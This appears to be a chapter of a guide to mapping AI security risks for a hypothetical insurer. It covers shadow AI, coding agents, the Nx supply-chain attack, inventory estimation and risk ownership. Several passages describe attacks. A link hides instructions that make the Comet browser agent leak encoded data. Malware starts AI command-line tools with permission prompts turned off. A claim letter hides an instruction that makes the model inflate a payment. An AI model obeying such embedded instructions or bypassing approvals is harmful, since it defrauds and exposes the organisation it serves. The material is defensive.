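AI voice cloning can make a firm's existing payment rules useless. A bookkeeper who has been told to speak to the director before making any unusual payment will believe she has done so if the caller sounds like the director. The rule now has to say that the bookkeeper places the call herself, to a number she already has. This also works against the older frauds in which criminals impersonated directors by phone and email without copying their voices. The finance director should be responsible for this rule, since she can promise in advance that nobody will get into trouble for hanging up on her.

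## Endpoints: laptops, browsers and coding tools

In AI security, "endpoint" can mean a device such as a laptop or phone, or a model endpoint on a server. A company can secure one kind while believing it has secured both. Suppose the insurer's workplace IT team reports that every endpoint now runs protection software, meaning every laptop and phone. A director who has just read about attacks on AI servers could think this includes the search server's model endpoint, which the IT team has never touched. Somebody could just as easily mark "endpoints" as done after the platform team puts a password on each model endpoint, even though that does not protect the laptops and phones.

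If a developer runs a model on her laptop with Ollama, the laptop is both an endpoint device and the host of a model endpoint. The platform team probably doesn't know about the model endpoint, so the IT team, which decides what staff may install, is responsible for the risk.

The endpoint surface consists of staff devices and the AI tools people run on them or reach through them. Even a building firm that has never bought an AI product may have staff using AI tools, because its bookkeeper can open a free chatbot in her browser. Security teams use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that people use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

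### What AI on a laptop can reach

A program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it. If a claims handler can open a folder, an AI tool she installs usually can too. The tool may also be able to read her saved passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep her logged in to websites. A thief who copies a session cookie can often use her account without logging in, much as the Drift thieves did with stolen tokens.

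Developers' laptops also hold source code, cloud keys and tokens for publishing software. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* describes a demonstration by LayerX, a browser security company Akamai recently bought. The coding tool Cursor kept its users' keys and session tokens in a database on the laptop, with little or no encryption. Any Cursor add-on, even one presented as a colour theme, could read that database without asking for special permission.

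### Chat tools in a browser tab

A chatbot in a browser tab receives only what somebody types, pastes or uploads, but that can still be a lot. According to Akamai, news outlets reported in early 2026 that a US government official had put internal documents from the cybersecurity agency CISA into a public AI tool. Akamai describes the official as highly trained.

Many companies look for such leaks with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which searches outgoing data for sensitive content. LayerX points out several gaps. Chatbot traffic is encrypted, so a network tool that doesn't decrypt it can identify the chatbot's address but can't read the prompt. Tools that check cloud services through the supplier's interface cover only services the company has approved. Security software on the laptop usually treats the browser as one program and can't distinguish a tab showing the staff handbook from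 one showing a chatbot.

LayerX, which sells a product that works inside the browser, understates what network monitoring can detect. Its competitor Netskope sells traffic inspection, and *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026) draws on Netskope customers' traffic from June 2025 to July 2026. Netskope can evidently distinguish personal accounts from company accounts and recognise source code in prompts. Neither method detects an employee photographing a medical report and uploading it from her own phone.

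### AI browsers and extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser. An AI extension that summarises web pages needs permission to read them, so it can collect text from the insurer's claims system as a handler works, without her pasting anything. Akamai reports that 73% of AI extensions asked for high or critical levels of permission, and that about 18% asked for access to cookies, compared with 7% of all extensions.

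Across Akamai's three company size groups, between 10% and 18% of employees had an AI extension. LayerX elsewhere gives 20.6% for all companies, which is higher than in any of those groups, so the figures are probably based on different definitions of an AI extension.

An AI browser has a built-in agent that can click, type and read on websites where the employee is already logged in. In 2025, LayerX researchers showed how to attack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, with a single link whose address contained instructions for the agent. When a user clicked the link, the agent collected private information, encoded it to get past security checks, and sent it to the attacker's server.

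A company's logs would record the employee's browser opening her email and then contacting a website, from her own laptop and under her own name. Software that searches for customers' names would not find them in the encoded text. Keeping an inventory of installed extensions and browsers is easier to get right than detecting this activity, and it lets the IT team remove the riskiest ones before an incident.

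### Coding agents

A command-line coding agent can read and change files and run programs. Netskope found Anthropic's Claude Code in use at 75% of organisations and OpenAI's Codex at 58%, each up from below 1% a year earlier. These figures count every organisation with at least one user, so they don't measure how widely the agents are used within each organisation.

Cyberhaven's *The 2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) reports 1,233% growth in six months for Claude's desktop agent, while use of AI web applications stalled. Growth from a small base can easily produce a figure this large. Still, the shift matters to a company whose controls are all in the browser, because a command-line agent doesn't use a browser.

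Security software on the laptop records which programs start and which files they open. It will show that an agent ran a command, but usually not why. The developer may have asked for it, the agent may have chosen it, or a hidden instruction in a file may have caused it. Many agents read an instruction file that comes with the project, and LayerX demonstrated in 2026 that an attacker who edits this file can make a coding assistant take unauthorised actions. The agent's own record of prompts and actions would help an investigator if the company copies it to a place that programs on the laptop can't change.

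### Models on the laptop

Netskope found Ollama, a tool for running AI models locally, at 41% of organisations. A network tool can record that somebody downloaded a model, but not the prompts and replies, which stay on the laptop.

This is partly an advantage for the medical report, since no outside company receives it. The insurer has no record of what the employee did with the report, but the report is no more exposed than the other files on her laptop. The remaining risks are malicious model files and Ollama servers that accept requests from other machines. The IT team can reduce both by providing a few checked models and configuring Ollama to accept requests only from the laptop it runs on.

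### The Nx attack

Nx is a free set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the public store for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner), Nx's own account of the attack, traces it to an automated check that passed the titles of proposed code changes to a command line without making them safe first. An attacker proposed a change with commands in the title, Nx's build system ran them, and after a few more steps the attacker had the token for publishing on npm.

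The malicious versions contained a script that ran as soon as a developer installed them. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes what the script did on Linux and macOS machines. It collected login keys, cryptocurrency wallets, and tokens for npm and GitHub. It also looked for AI command-line tools, including Claude and Gemini, and prompted them to search the disk for sensitive files. It started them with options such as "dangerously skip permissions", which turn off the approval requests an agent normally makes before it acts. It then uploaded what it had collected to a public page in the victim's own GitHub account.

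Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to find and steal data. Wiz saw the AI search succeed in hundreds of cases, though the AI companies' safeguards sometimes stopped it. The leaked material included more than a thousand working GitHub tokens and roughly 20,000 files.

The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi. Two days later, after they had been removed, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 5,500 private code repositories belonging to over 400 people and organisations.

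The AI tools were probably not essential to the attack. Ordinary code in the script could take the GitHub tokens, which were all the attacker needed for the second stage, and Wiz doesn't separate what the AI tools found from what the script found on its own. But the attack exposes a weakness in agents' permission prompts, a common control. The prompts help when an agent makes a mistake, but they can't stop another program on the same laptop from starting the agent with the prompts turned off.

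Wiz found that the malware often ran through Nx's add-on for a popular code editor, so some victims may not have chosen to install the new version. Developers were therefore better protected if their laptops held few secrets. Strumpflohner advises against keeping tokens in plain text in configuration files.

### Attacks in 2026

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorized update to Cline, a coding assistant. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the only change was an added line that installed an AI agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a popular product, not malware, but developers who installed the update now had an agent on their laptops that neither they nor their employers had chosen. An IT team that found it later could easily have blamed the developer for installing it.

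Both attacks relied on npm running a package's script during installation. On 8 July 2026, npm stopped doing this by default. Yassin and Rapoport (2026) report in *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* that attackers adapted in less than a month. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program, began placing its commands in the configuration files of code editors and AI agents. The commands ran when a developer opened the project or started an agent session.

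Attackers also try to steal those configuration files. A malicious 2026 version of the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden searched laptops for the settings of five AI coding tools, according to Khare, who draws on an analysis by the security company JFrog. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts AI agent tooling as a delivery route in at least 14 of the 59 supply-chain campaigns the company tracked from June 2024 to June 2026. The company chose which campaigns to track, so the count shows that attackers use this route regularly but not how common it is overall.

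### How much shadow AI there is

Most figures on shadow AI come from companies that sell protection against it. Logs are still better evidence than surveys, because employees may forget or hide what they pasted. Besides Netskope and Akamai, two sources draw on large numbers of recorded events or prompts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines data up to November 2025 from almost a hundred contributors. Turner's *1 in 5 GenAI File Uploads Contain Sensitive Enterprise Info* reports Harmonic Security's analysis of one million prompts and 20,000 files from a single quarter.

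| Source | What it measured | What the measuring company sells | Use of AI | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Customers' network traffic | Traffic inspection | 59% of staff each week at the median organisation; 30% of AI users have only personal accounts, 14% use both kinds | 69 attempts a week to send data against company rules, at the average organisation |
| Akamai | Activity in customers' browsers | Browser security | 18% of staff write prompts each week; 47% of conversations run through personal accounts | No comparable figure |
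| Verizon | DLP events and other records from contributors | Network and security services | 45% of employees are regular users; 67% of users have non-company accounts | Source code is the most common type in 858,440 events |
| Turner | A sample of prompts and files | Data protection for AI tools | No comparable figure | 4.4% of prompts and 22% of files |

Netskope's figure for weekly use is more than three times Akamai's. This may be partly because Akamai counts people who write prompts in a browser, while Netskope counts traffic to AI applications more broadly. The two companies also have different customers, so an insurer that wants to know its own figure has to measure it.

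Estimates of activity on personal accounts are more consistent. Netskope found that 44% of AI users use a personal account at least some of the time. Akamai's 47% is a share of conversations, and it excludes those of people who sign in to a personal subscription with their work email address. Those conversations make up 14.4% of the conversations on company identities, and including them brings the share outside company licences to about 55%.

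Verizon's report describes the 45% of employees as regular users of AI, "authorized or not", so the figure includes people who use only the tool their employer gave them. But the press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that use of *unapproved* AI tripled to 45%, and LayerX repeats this version.

Counts of sensitive data depend on the rules a company has set. An earlier Netskope report, covering 2025, found that half of organisations had no enforceable data rules for AI applications, which meant that much of what their staff sent never registered as a violation. It also found that 3% of AI users at the average organisation broke a rule in a given month. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that, in a survey of 6,500 people, 43% said they share sensitive work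 information with AI tools. The 3% and 43% figures are compatible if many people share sensitive information occasionally and most employers don't detect it.

The amount of data sent to an AI tool is a poor guide to risk. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the traffic-inspection company Zscaler saw transfers of company data to AI tools rise by 93% in a year, with 38% of these transfers going to the writing checker Grammarly. Because Grammarly checks text as people write, it may receive many harmless emails, while a single sensitive medical report barely affects the total.

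### Bans, blocks and approved tools

A written ban on AI tools doesn't prevent anyone from pasting a report into one, but a network block does, at least on the company's connection. Netskope found that 90% of organisations block some AI applications, and that the average organisation's blocks stop people from using ten of them. The number of AI applications Netskope tracks rose fivefold in a year, but the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope concludes that blocking works well.

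LayerX argues that bans fail because employees work around them. It notes that companies that banned public AI tools in 2023 still contribute to Verizon's 45% figure. But that figure includes approved use, and Verizon doesn't break it down by company policy, so it can't show whether bans failed.

Many people suspect, plausibly, that bans move AI use to personal phones, but neither Netskope nor LayerX measured this. Netskope's success with blocks could mean that employees gave up on those applications or opened them on another device. This is one of the few questions here for which a survey is better than a log, so an insurer could learn more by asking its staff anonymously.

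There is better evidence for offering an approved tool. During 2025, the share of AI users with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62% in Netskope's data, and the share using personal ones fell from 78% to 47%. By July 2026 the figures were 70% and 44%. Companies that provide accounts may also block more applications, so the accounts may not explain all of the drop in personal use. Nor do they replace personal use completely. The share of AI users with both kinds of account rose from 4% to 14% between the start of 2025 and July 2026, perhaps because the approved tool lacks a feature people want.

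An approved tool also makes employees less likely to download a fake installer. Netskope reports that criminals offer these for AI applications, and an employee who gets the real installer from the IT team has no reason to search for it online.

A managed browser, or an extension that the company controls, allows finer rules because it can check the text, the website and the account together. If a handler pastes a medical report into a personal account, the browser can warn her, block the paste or remove the patient's name, but it can allow the same paste in the company's account. However, this software reads everything employees write in the browser, including private messages, and it doesn't cover coding agents outside the browser.

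For the pasted medical report, the insurer should probably combine a browser warning with an approved chatbot that is good enough for the job, and use network blocks for the few applications it never wants anyone to use.

### Sandboxes and separate accounts for agents

Coding agents need different controls, because most of the danger comes from what they can access. A company can run them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a virtual machine that contains the project's files but not the developer's passwords, browser or other folders. It can also limit which internet addresses programs in the sandbox may contact.

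Sandboxing only the agent would not have stopped the Nx attack, because the malicious script ran during installation, outside the sandbox, and could have read the developer's files directly. The developer would have had to install Nx inside the sandbox too. This is less convenient because some work needs access to real systems, and every exception weakens the sandbox.

A separate account gives the agent its own login, with access only to the projects it works on. It makes the logs clearer and is easy to cancel, like a separate key for each application. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, reports that the security company Sophos also recommends requiring manual verification before an agent gains access to anything new and setting alerts for unusual behaviour.

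The separate account helps only if the agent can't use the developer's login. An agent that has its own GitHub account but runs in the developer's account on the laptop can still read her saved tokens, so the two controls work much better together.

### An unapproved tool server

Suppose the insurer has approved a coding assistant and installed it on a laptop its IT team manages. A developer wants the assistant to read scanned claim letters, so she connects it to a tool server she found online. A tool server is a program that offers tools to AI assistants, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant and the laptop are both approved, but the claim letters now go to someone the insurer doesn't know. The developer may well not realize she has taken on a new supplier, since she thinks of this as changing a setting.

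Where the server runs determines what the insurer can see. A remote server shows up in the network logs as a connection to an unfamiliar address. Netskope found that this kind of traffic rose by 375% in ten weeks, but its count excludes servers running on the laptop. The assistant starts those like any other program, and they may leave no trace on the network until they connect to another machine.

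The insurer has no contract with the server's operator through which it could have prevented this. If the assistant lets an administrator restrict which servers it may use, the IT team could have prevented it, and the risk belongs to endpoints. If the assistant has no such setting, the manager of the supplier contract could have asked for one or chosen another product, so the risk belongs to vendors. The risk also belongs to vendors if the IT team checked and approved the server and the operator later changed what its tools do.

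The developer could instead add the server to her online account with the assistant's supplier. The supplier would then send the letters directly to the server, so controls on the laptop would not detect the transfer. The administrator of the insurer's account with the supplier has to turn such connections off.

The IT team should approve an assistant together with the servers it may use, and monitor the file that lists them, since both developers and malware can add entries. A short list of checked servers, with requests for others answered within a day or two, gives the developer less reason to upload her scanned letters by hand to the same website. Forbidding all servers would be simpler, but she would still have the letters to read and could upload them herself.

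## How an organisation builds and maintains its map

The insurer's IT team can keep a list of approved tool servers. The platform team has a list of model endpoints, the contracts manager has a folder of suppliers, and the head of claims knows which decisions depend on the assistant. None of these sources shows that a customer's letter passes through all four areas before it leads to a payment. A map combines this information and records where the organisation uses AI, what each use consists of, how data moves between the parts, who owns each part, what could go wrong and which control should prevent it.

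A company should first find its AI uses, then record their parts, and then draw the data flows and trust boundaries between those parts. It should name owners only after that, because an owner named earlier would be responsible for things nobody has listed. The owners then describe possible losses, rank them and attach controls. The last step is to decide which events require an update to the map. This step is the easiest to skip because the map looks finished without it.

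Each entry in the map should be a use of AI rather than a product. Summarising claim letters and drafting replies to complaints may run on the same rented model, but they can lose money in different ways and for different managers.

### Where to look

No single source finds everything, and each source misses different things.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | AI services that staff and programs contact from company machines | Models that run on a laptop, personal phones, and AI inside a product whose address the company already trusts |
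| Purchase records | Paid tools, and usually the person who asked for them | Free tools, open-source components, and features that a vendor adds to an old contract |
| Code scans | AI libraries, model files and model addresses in the company's own programs | Bought products, workflows that staff build on a web page, and code outside the scanned folders |
| Access grants | Outside products that hold a token for email, files or customer records | Chatbots that staff paste text into, and agents that use an employee's own login |
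| Staff interviews | What people use the output for | Whatever people forget, hide or don't recognise as AI |

Megas and colleagues warn that AI embedded in existing systems is hard to track, especially in third-party products. The insurer's meeting software, for example, still sends its traffic to the vendor's usual address, and its new summariser may use permissions the vendor already had. The insurer is likely to find the summariser only by interviewing staff, and "who writes up your calls?" is a better question than "do you use AI?"

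The list of access grants is probably the best place to start, because an administrator can often export it in an afternoon and every product on it can already read company records.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Suppose the network logs show 60 AI tools and the purchase records show 40, with 24 tools in both. The insurer then knows of 76 tools (60 + 40 − 24). It can also estimate how many it has missed. The logs found 24 of the 40 purchased tools, or 60%. If they found 60% of all tools, and that came to 60 tools, there must be about 100 in total:

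60 × 40 / 24 = 100

About 24 tools are therefore still hidden. This estimate uses capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see all at once. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to suicides in Cambodia, which has no adequate official statistics. One newspaper reported 106 suicides in 2012 and another reported 64, with only 12 in both. Together they reported 158 suicides, and the estimated total is 534.

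They use Chapman's version, which still works when the lists don't overlap. If the lists contain *a* and *b* items and share *m*, the estimate is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 99 tools for the insurer. The standard formula for its variance is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)), or about 89 here. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 81 to 117 tools, so between 5 and 41 could be hidden.

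Even that interval may be too narrow. For the Cambodian data, the standard formula gives 300 to 769 deaths. Sangnawakij and colleagues prefer to simulate many new pairs of lists from a population that includes the estimated hidden cases, which gives 360 to 941.

All this assumes that a tool on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. The assumption fails because popular tools are more likely to be on both. A chatbot that 300 employees use will almost certainly appear in the logs, and somebody has probably bought a licence for it, while one that a single employee uses once a week may be on neither list.

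Suppose the insurer really has 200 tools, of which 40 are popular and 160 obscure. The logs catch 90% of the popular tools and 15% of the obscure ones, or 36 + 24 = 60 tools. The purchase records catch 60% of the popular tools and 10% of the obscure ones, or 24 + 16 = 40. If the two sources are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 21.6 + 2.4 = 24. The insurer would see the same three numbers as before and estimate 100 tools, but 124 tools, nearly all obscure, would be hidden instead of 24.

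The estimate fails because it assumes the logs catch all tools at the same rate as purchased ones. Purchased tools are mostly popular, so the logs seem to catch 60% when they catch 30%. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that unequal chances of capture produce this kind of dependence between lists. Sangnawakij and colleagues consider it the most likely case in practice, so the insurer should treat 24 hidden tools as a minimum.

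Estimating popular and obscure tools separately would fix the problem in principle, but the overlap among obscure tools would be only two or three. The estimate for that group would be 192 with an overlap of two and 128 with an overlap of three.

The estimate can also be too high. If purchasing lists a tool under its maker's name and the logs list it under a web address, a careless comparison will count it twice. Missing six such matches would cut the overlap to 18 and raise the estimate to 133. Tools that people adopt or drop between the two searches also distort the result, so both lists should cover the same weeks. The estimate will also be too high if the lists favour different tools, with free chatbots in the logs and desktop software in the purchase records.

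The insurer can't tell from two lists alone which of these problems it has. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, and the insurer has five.

It may be easier to test the logs directly. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes software teams that apply the same arithmetic to the flaws found by code reviewers and by testers, and others that plant flaws to measure how many their testers catch. The insurer could similarly ask ten employees to use obscure AI tools for a week, with no company data, then check the logs for those tools. If only two turn up, the insurer shouldn't assume that the logs capture 60% of AI tools.

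The hidden tools also lower coverage, the share of AI assets that have an owner and working controls. If 57 of the 76 known tools have both, the insurer could report coverage of 75%. If there were actually 100 tools in total, the true figure would be 57%, and with 200 it would be under 29%.

### Recording the parts

The NIST draft by Megas and colleagues calls for inventories of AI models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. This list appears only in the advice on using AI for security work, while the advice on protecting AI systems in general relies on standard inventory practice. But the list suits a claims assistant just as well. Of its items, permissions are the most likely to be missing from an ordinary software inventory.

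The draft asks for more detail about data. An inventory should record where a dataset came from and the conditions attached to it, such as use agreements and consent. It should also cover changes that a program makes to the data in memory during training, since these leave no altered file for anyone to find later. The insurer would need this for its fraud model but not for the model it rents. (NIST now calls the project the Cyber SI Profile.)

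An inventory lists a company's AI systems, and an AI bill of materials lists what one of those systems is made of. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. It has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The elements are voluntary and add to the general elements for any software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

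Several elements would answer questions that the insurer now has to ask its suppliers one at a time. A model's description includes its lineage, so the insurer can trace a flaw in one model to the models that developers built from it. The data usage entry can record whether the supplier uses customers' input to improve the model. The data flow entry includes outside services that the system calls, so the insurer could find that three vendors depend on one model provider.

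The insurer won't be able to fill in other entries. It can't compute a hash of a rented model's weights, for example, because it has never held the file. The G7 group says to write "unknown" in that case, which is still useful because it separates the models the insurer could check from those it has to take on trust.

Commenters on the NIST draft disagreed about whether it should mention AI bills of materials. Some thought auditors needed them, while others considered the standards and tools too immature. NIST prefers to keep them as a supplement to ordinary software lists. Its proposed fields include system prompts (the developers' standing instructions to a model) and vector database settings, which the G7 list does not include as separate elements. The insurer should record both for its own assistant, because a developer can change the assistant's behaviour by editing one sentence of the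 prompt.

The G7 group acknowledges that a list does little for security until a company connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The list also omits much of what the map needs, including which manager depends on the system's output and how many proposals she approves in an hour.

### Drawing the flows

Megas and colleagues suggest sorting network traffic by whether it comes from the organisation's people, its ordinary programs, its AI, or outside. A connection to an unfamiliar website at three in the morning means something different in each case. The sorting works only if agents have their own logins, since otherwise an agent's traffic looks like its user's.

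The drawing can be simple. Each arrow represents one movement of data or commands, and the insurer labels it with what moves, which credential the sender uses and what the receiver checks. If an arrow crosses a trust boundary and its label lists no check by the receiver, the insurer has a gap to address.

The drawing for the claims assistant shows a customer's letter coming in, a request going to the model supplier, the supplier's reply coming back, and a proposal going to the payment system. People tend to forget the check on the reply because it comes from a company they pay. The handler also belongs in the drawing because she must approve any payment above the assistant's own limit.

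### Owners, scenarios and ranks

A risk register is a table with one row for each risk. The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has columns for the description, likelihood, impact, response, cost of the response, owner and status. The risk owner is accountable for keeping the risk within the enterprise's requirements, and may leave the daily work to a risk manager. In the owner column, the insurer should name a person and a deputy rather than a team, so that staff know whom to call outside working hours.

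According to NIST, a complete scenario describes the source of uncertainty, the conditions that make a loss possible, the resources affected and the result. NIST's example is construction work that cuts an unprotected cable and leaves the finance systems unavailable. A prompt injection scenario therefore needs more than the name of the attack, for example "A customer hides an instruction in a letter, the application accepts the amount unchecked, and the insurer overpays by £2,800". This description also shows which two people to ask about it.

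The owners can rank scenarios by multiplying likelihood by impact. With the invented figures used so far, unread approvals are the top risk, costing the insurer £80,000 a month, or £960,000 a year, even without an attacker. A theft of letters from the model supplier has a 2% chance each year, so if it would cost £5 million, the expected loss is £100,000 a year. A stolen gateway key costs £126,000 over a weekend, so if that happens once in ten years, the expected loss is £12,600 a year.

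These products of likelihood and impact can mislead, because a single £5 million loss might ruin a small insurer that would survive smaller, regular losses with the same average. NIST's template keeps likelihood and impact in separate columns, so a director can spot the ruinous risks. The order of work doesn't have to follow the ranking exactly. An engineer can set a spending cap on the key in an afternoon, so it makes sense to do it this week even though the risk it addresses ranks last.

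Owners also have to agree on whether their estimates take existing controls into account. If the head of claims assumes no controls and the platform manager assumes all of them, their estimates can't be compared. NIST generally assumes that estimates account for existing controls, since most companies have already done something about most risks. Once the risks are ranked, the top few should go into the company-wide register, where directors can weigh them against other risks, such as storms and interest rates. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes how technology registers can feed a company-wide profile.

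### Events that force an update

If 5% of the map's entries go out of date each month, 46% will be wrong after a year (1 − 0.95¹²). An annual review is therefore not enough. The following events should force an update to the entries they affect:

- a supplier or developer changes a model, a system prompt or a tool
- somebody gives an AI system a new permission, data source or payment limit
- the company signs, renews or ends a contract, or a vendor adds an AI feature
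- an owner changes jobs
- an incident or a near miss occurs
- the company retires a system, including any index or log it leaves behind

When a model changes version, the organisation should edit its entry in the map and retest each control that depends on the model. Megas and colleagues point out that even a small change to an AI system can have effects that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result.

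People forget to report changes, so the insurer should tie map updates to steps they can't skip. The platform team could require a map entry number before issuing a key, and purchasing could require one before making a payment. If keys expired every six months, somebody would have to confirm the entry to keep access. These checks would miss free tools used in a browser, so the insurer would still have to repeat the search, perhaps every quarter.

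### The insurer's map

The table gives one main scenario for each surface. A real map would have many more rows, with names instead of job titles.

| Surface | Asset | Owner | Main scenario | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Policy files and search index | Head of records | Someone adds a false policy wording, and the assistant proposes payments that the policies exclude | A policy expert approves each document before it enters the index | A tester puts a marked false document in the shared folder each quarter, and searches don't return it |
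| Software | Claims application | Lead developer | A hidden instruction in a letter inflates a proposal | Code checks the amount against the cover, and blocks roof payments above £5,000 until the builder confirms the quote | Results of test letters with hidden instructions, repeated after every model change |
| Infrastructure | AI gateway and its keys | Platform manager | A thief steals the assistant's key and runs up a bill | A daily spending cap, an hourly alert and someone on duty | Minutes until staff cancel a test key in an unannounced weekend drill |
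| Vendors | Rented model | Contracts manager | Thieves take stored claim letters from the supplier | The application removes names before sending, and the contract limits storage to 30 days | A monthly sample of 100 requests contains no names; for deletion, only the supplier's word |
| Business processes | Payment approvals | Head of claims | Handlers approve wrong proposals unread | A limit on proposals per hour, and full review of a random 5% | Share of planted errors that handlers catch |
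| Endpoints | Staff laptops and browsers | Workplace IT manager | An employee pastes a medical report into an unapproved chatbot | A browser warning, and an approved chatbot | Share of test pastes of an invented report that trigger the warning |

The last column is the hardest to fill in honestly. A signed policy or a setting proves only that someone intended to have a control, whereas a test can show that the control doesn't work. The vendor row has the weakest evidence because the insurer can't inspect the supplier's storage. The map should show this weakness, which identical green ticks would hide.

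### From a letter to a payment

Suppose a customer has £2,000 of storm damage and cover of up to £15,000. In her letter, she hides an instruction for the model to enter £4,800.

1. The records system files her letter as correspondence, so it stays out of the policy index. The control on data works, but this attack doesn't need the index.
2. The application removes her name and sends the letter through the gateway. The request costs a few pence, far below the spending cap.
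3. The supplier's model fills in the claim form. It follows the hidden sentence and writes £4,800 in the amount field.
4. The application compares £4,800 with the cover and with the £5,000 threshold. The amount passes both checks, and the application enters a proposal.
5. A handler opens the proposal on her laptop. The browser software looks for data leaving the laptop, and none does. The builder's quote for £2,000 is one click away, but she has thirty proposals to go and approves this one.
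6. The payment system sends £4,800 to the account on file. The account isn't new, so the payment isn't subject to a 24-hour hold.

Every technical control on this path worked as intended, but the payment still depended on whether one person opened an attachment. When the owners go through the path together, they might find a worse problem that neither row of the map would show on its own. The lead developer may have chosen the £5,000 threshold on the assumption that handlers check everything below it, while the head of claims told handlers to concentrate on large claims because the software checks the amounts.

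One remedy is for the application to read the quote separately from the letter and stop any claim in which the two amounts differ. A customer who also forged the quote would still get past this check.

### Where an agent belongs

An agent belongs in several rows. Suppose a claims handler has a desktop agent that emails builders who haven't sent their quotes. The model comes from a supplier, so it belongs under vendors. The agent's login to the claims mailbox is a credential, so it belongs under infrastructure. The program runs on the handler's laptop, which is an endpoint. Chasing builders, with the authority to write in the insurer's name, belongs under the claims department's business processes.

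The insurer should split the agent into these four parts and list each under its own surface, because their owners can do different things. The contracts manager can ask about the model, the platform manager can limit what the login can access, the IT manager can put the program in a sandbox, and the head of claims can let the agent ask for quotes but not accept them.

However, splitting the agent can hide a dangerous combination, such as the claims assistant's payment limit and its access to bank details. An agent that can both read the whole mailbox and email strangers can send a customer's medical report to a builder.

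One person therefore has to be accountable for the whole agent. The head of claims is the best choice here, because she wanted the task done and can decide to do without it. A RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) can list the four other people as responsible for their parts of the agent and her as accountable for all of it. Her entry should list everything the agent can read and do, and how to stop it. The other four must ask her before widening any of the agent's permissions.

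She has to get a plain answer from the platform manager about what the login gives access to, and refuse to run the agent until she does. She doesn't have to inspect the login herself, so she can do this even if she knows nothing about credentials. Her lack of knowledge is still a fair concern, and NIST counts the knowledge and training of the people in charge of a risk as a significant risk in itself.

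The insurer can't determine from a supplier's documents how freely the agent should act. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a system's level of autonomy to its list, since this would help a company judge the damage from a compromise, but decided against making it a separate element. The insurer therefore has to record the agent's level of autonomy itself, along with the conditions under which the agent must start asking before each email. The insurer should also compare the agent's log with the mail server's, because either may be incomplete. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to this problem.

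Choosing the accountable person is harder for a general office assistant that 300 employees use for different tasks. No department head asked for all of those tasks, and making every user accountable would be no better than making no one accountable. The workplace IT manager should be responsible for the assistant as a whole, because he can limit it or switch it off for everyone. Once a department relies on it for a particular job, such as following up with builders, that job needs its own entry and accountable manager.

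## Is a programme that covers only some surfaces incomplete?

In the insurer's ranking, unread approvals cost nearly ten times as much a year as a theft from the model supplier, and 76 times as much as a stolen gateway key. The finance director could reasonably ask why she should pay for controls on all six surfaces. Her question might be aimed at any of these claims:

- The map should include every surface.
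- Every surface should have some control.
- Every surface deserves equal effort.

Mapping every surface takes little work, and she can't sensibly decide to leave the laptops unprotected until she knows what they can reach. Equal effort is a bad idea because, as she has noticed, it would spend as much on a £12,600 risk as on a £960,000 one. The real disagreement is about whether every surface should have some control.

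### The argument for some control everywhere

The argument has three premises:

1. Each surface offers a route to a serious loss.
2. Controls on one surface do not close the routes through another.
3. Attackers or accidents reach the routes that stay open.

It follows that a company with an uncontrolled surface is still exposed to a serious loss, however well it protects the others.

The insurer could suffer a loss through any of the surfaces, but not every company could. The twelve-person building firm runs no AI servers, so it has no AI infrastructure to protect and only needs someone to notice if it starts running them.

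Most controls protect only one surface. A browser warning on a laptop won't catch a false policy wording in the search index. But some of the most useful controls work across several. A daily payment limit caps the damage whether it comes from a false wording, a hidden instruction or a careless approval.

The premises also show only that the company is exposed. To conclude that it should have a control, we also need to know that some available control costs less than the loss it prevents. Suppose a surface has a 5% chance each year of a £1 million loss, or £50,000 a year on average. A control that halves the chance saves £25,000 a year, so it is worth buying for £10,000 but not for £40,000, unless the loss would ruin the company. The first control on a neglected surface is usually cheap, like the spending cap on the gateway key, but a fifth may well cost more than it saves.

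### Six routes to a loss

Suppose the insurer has one route to a serious loss on each surface, and each route has an independent 5% chance of causing a loss in a given year. The table compares ways of reducing the risk.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer does nothing | 1 − 0.95⁶ | 26.5% |
| It closes three routes completely | 1 − 0.95³ | 14.3% |
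| It halves the chance on all six | 1 − 0.975⁶ | 14.1% |
| It closes three, and half the blocked risk moves to the others | 1 − 0.925³ | 20.9% |
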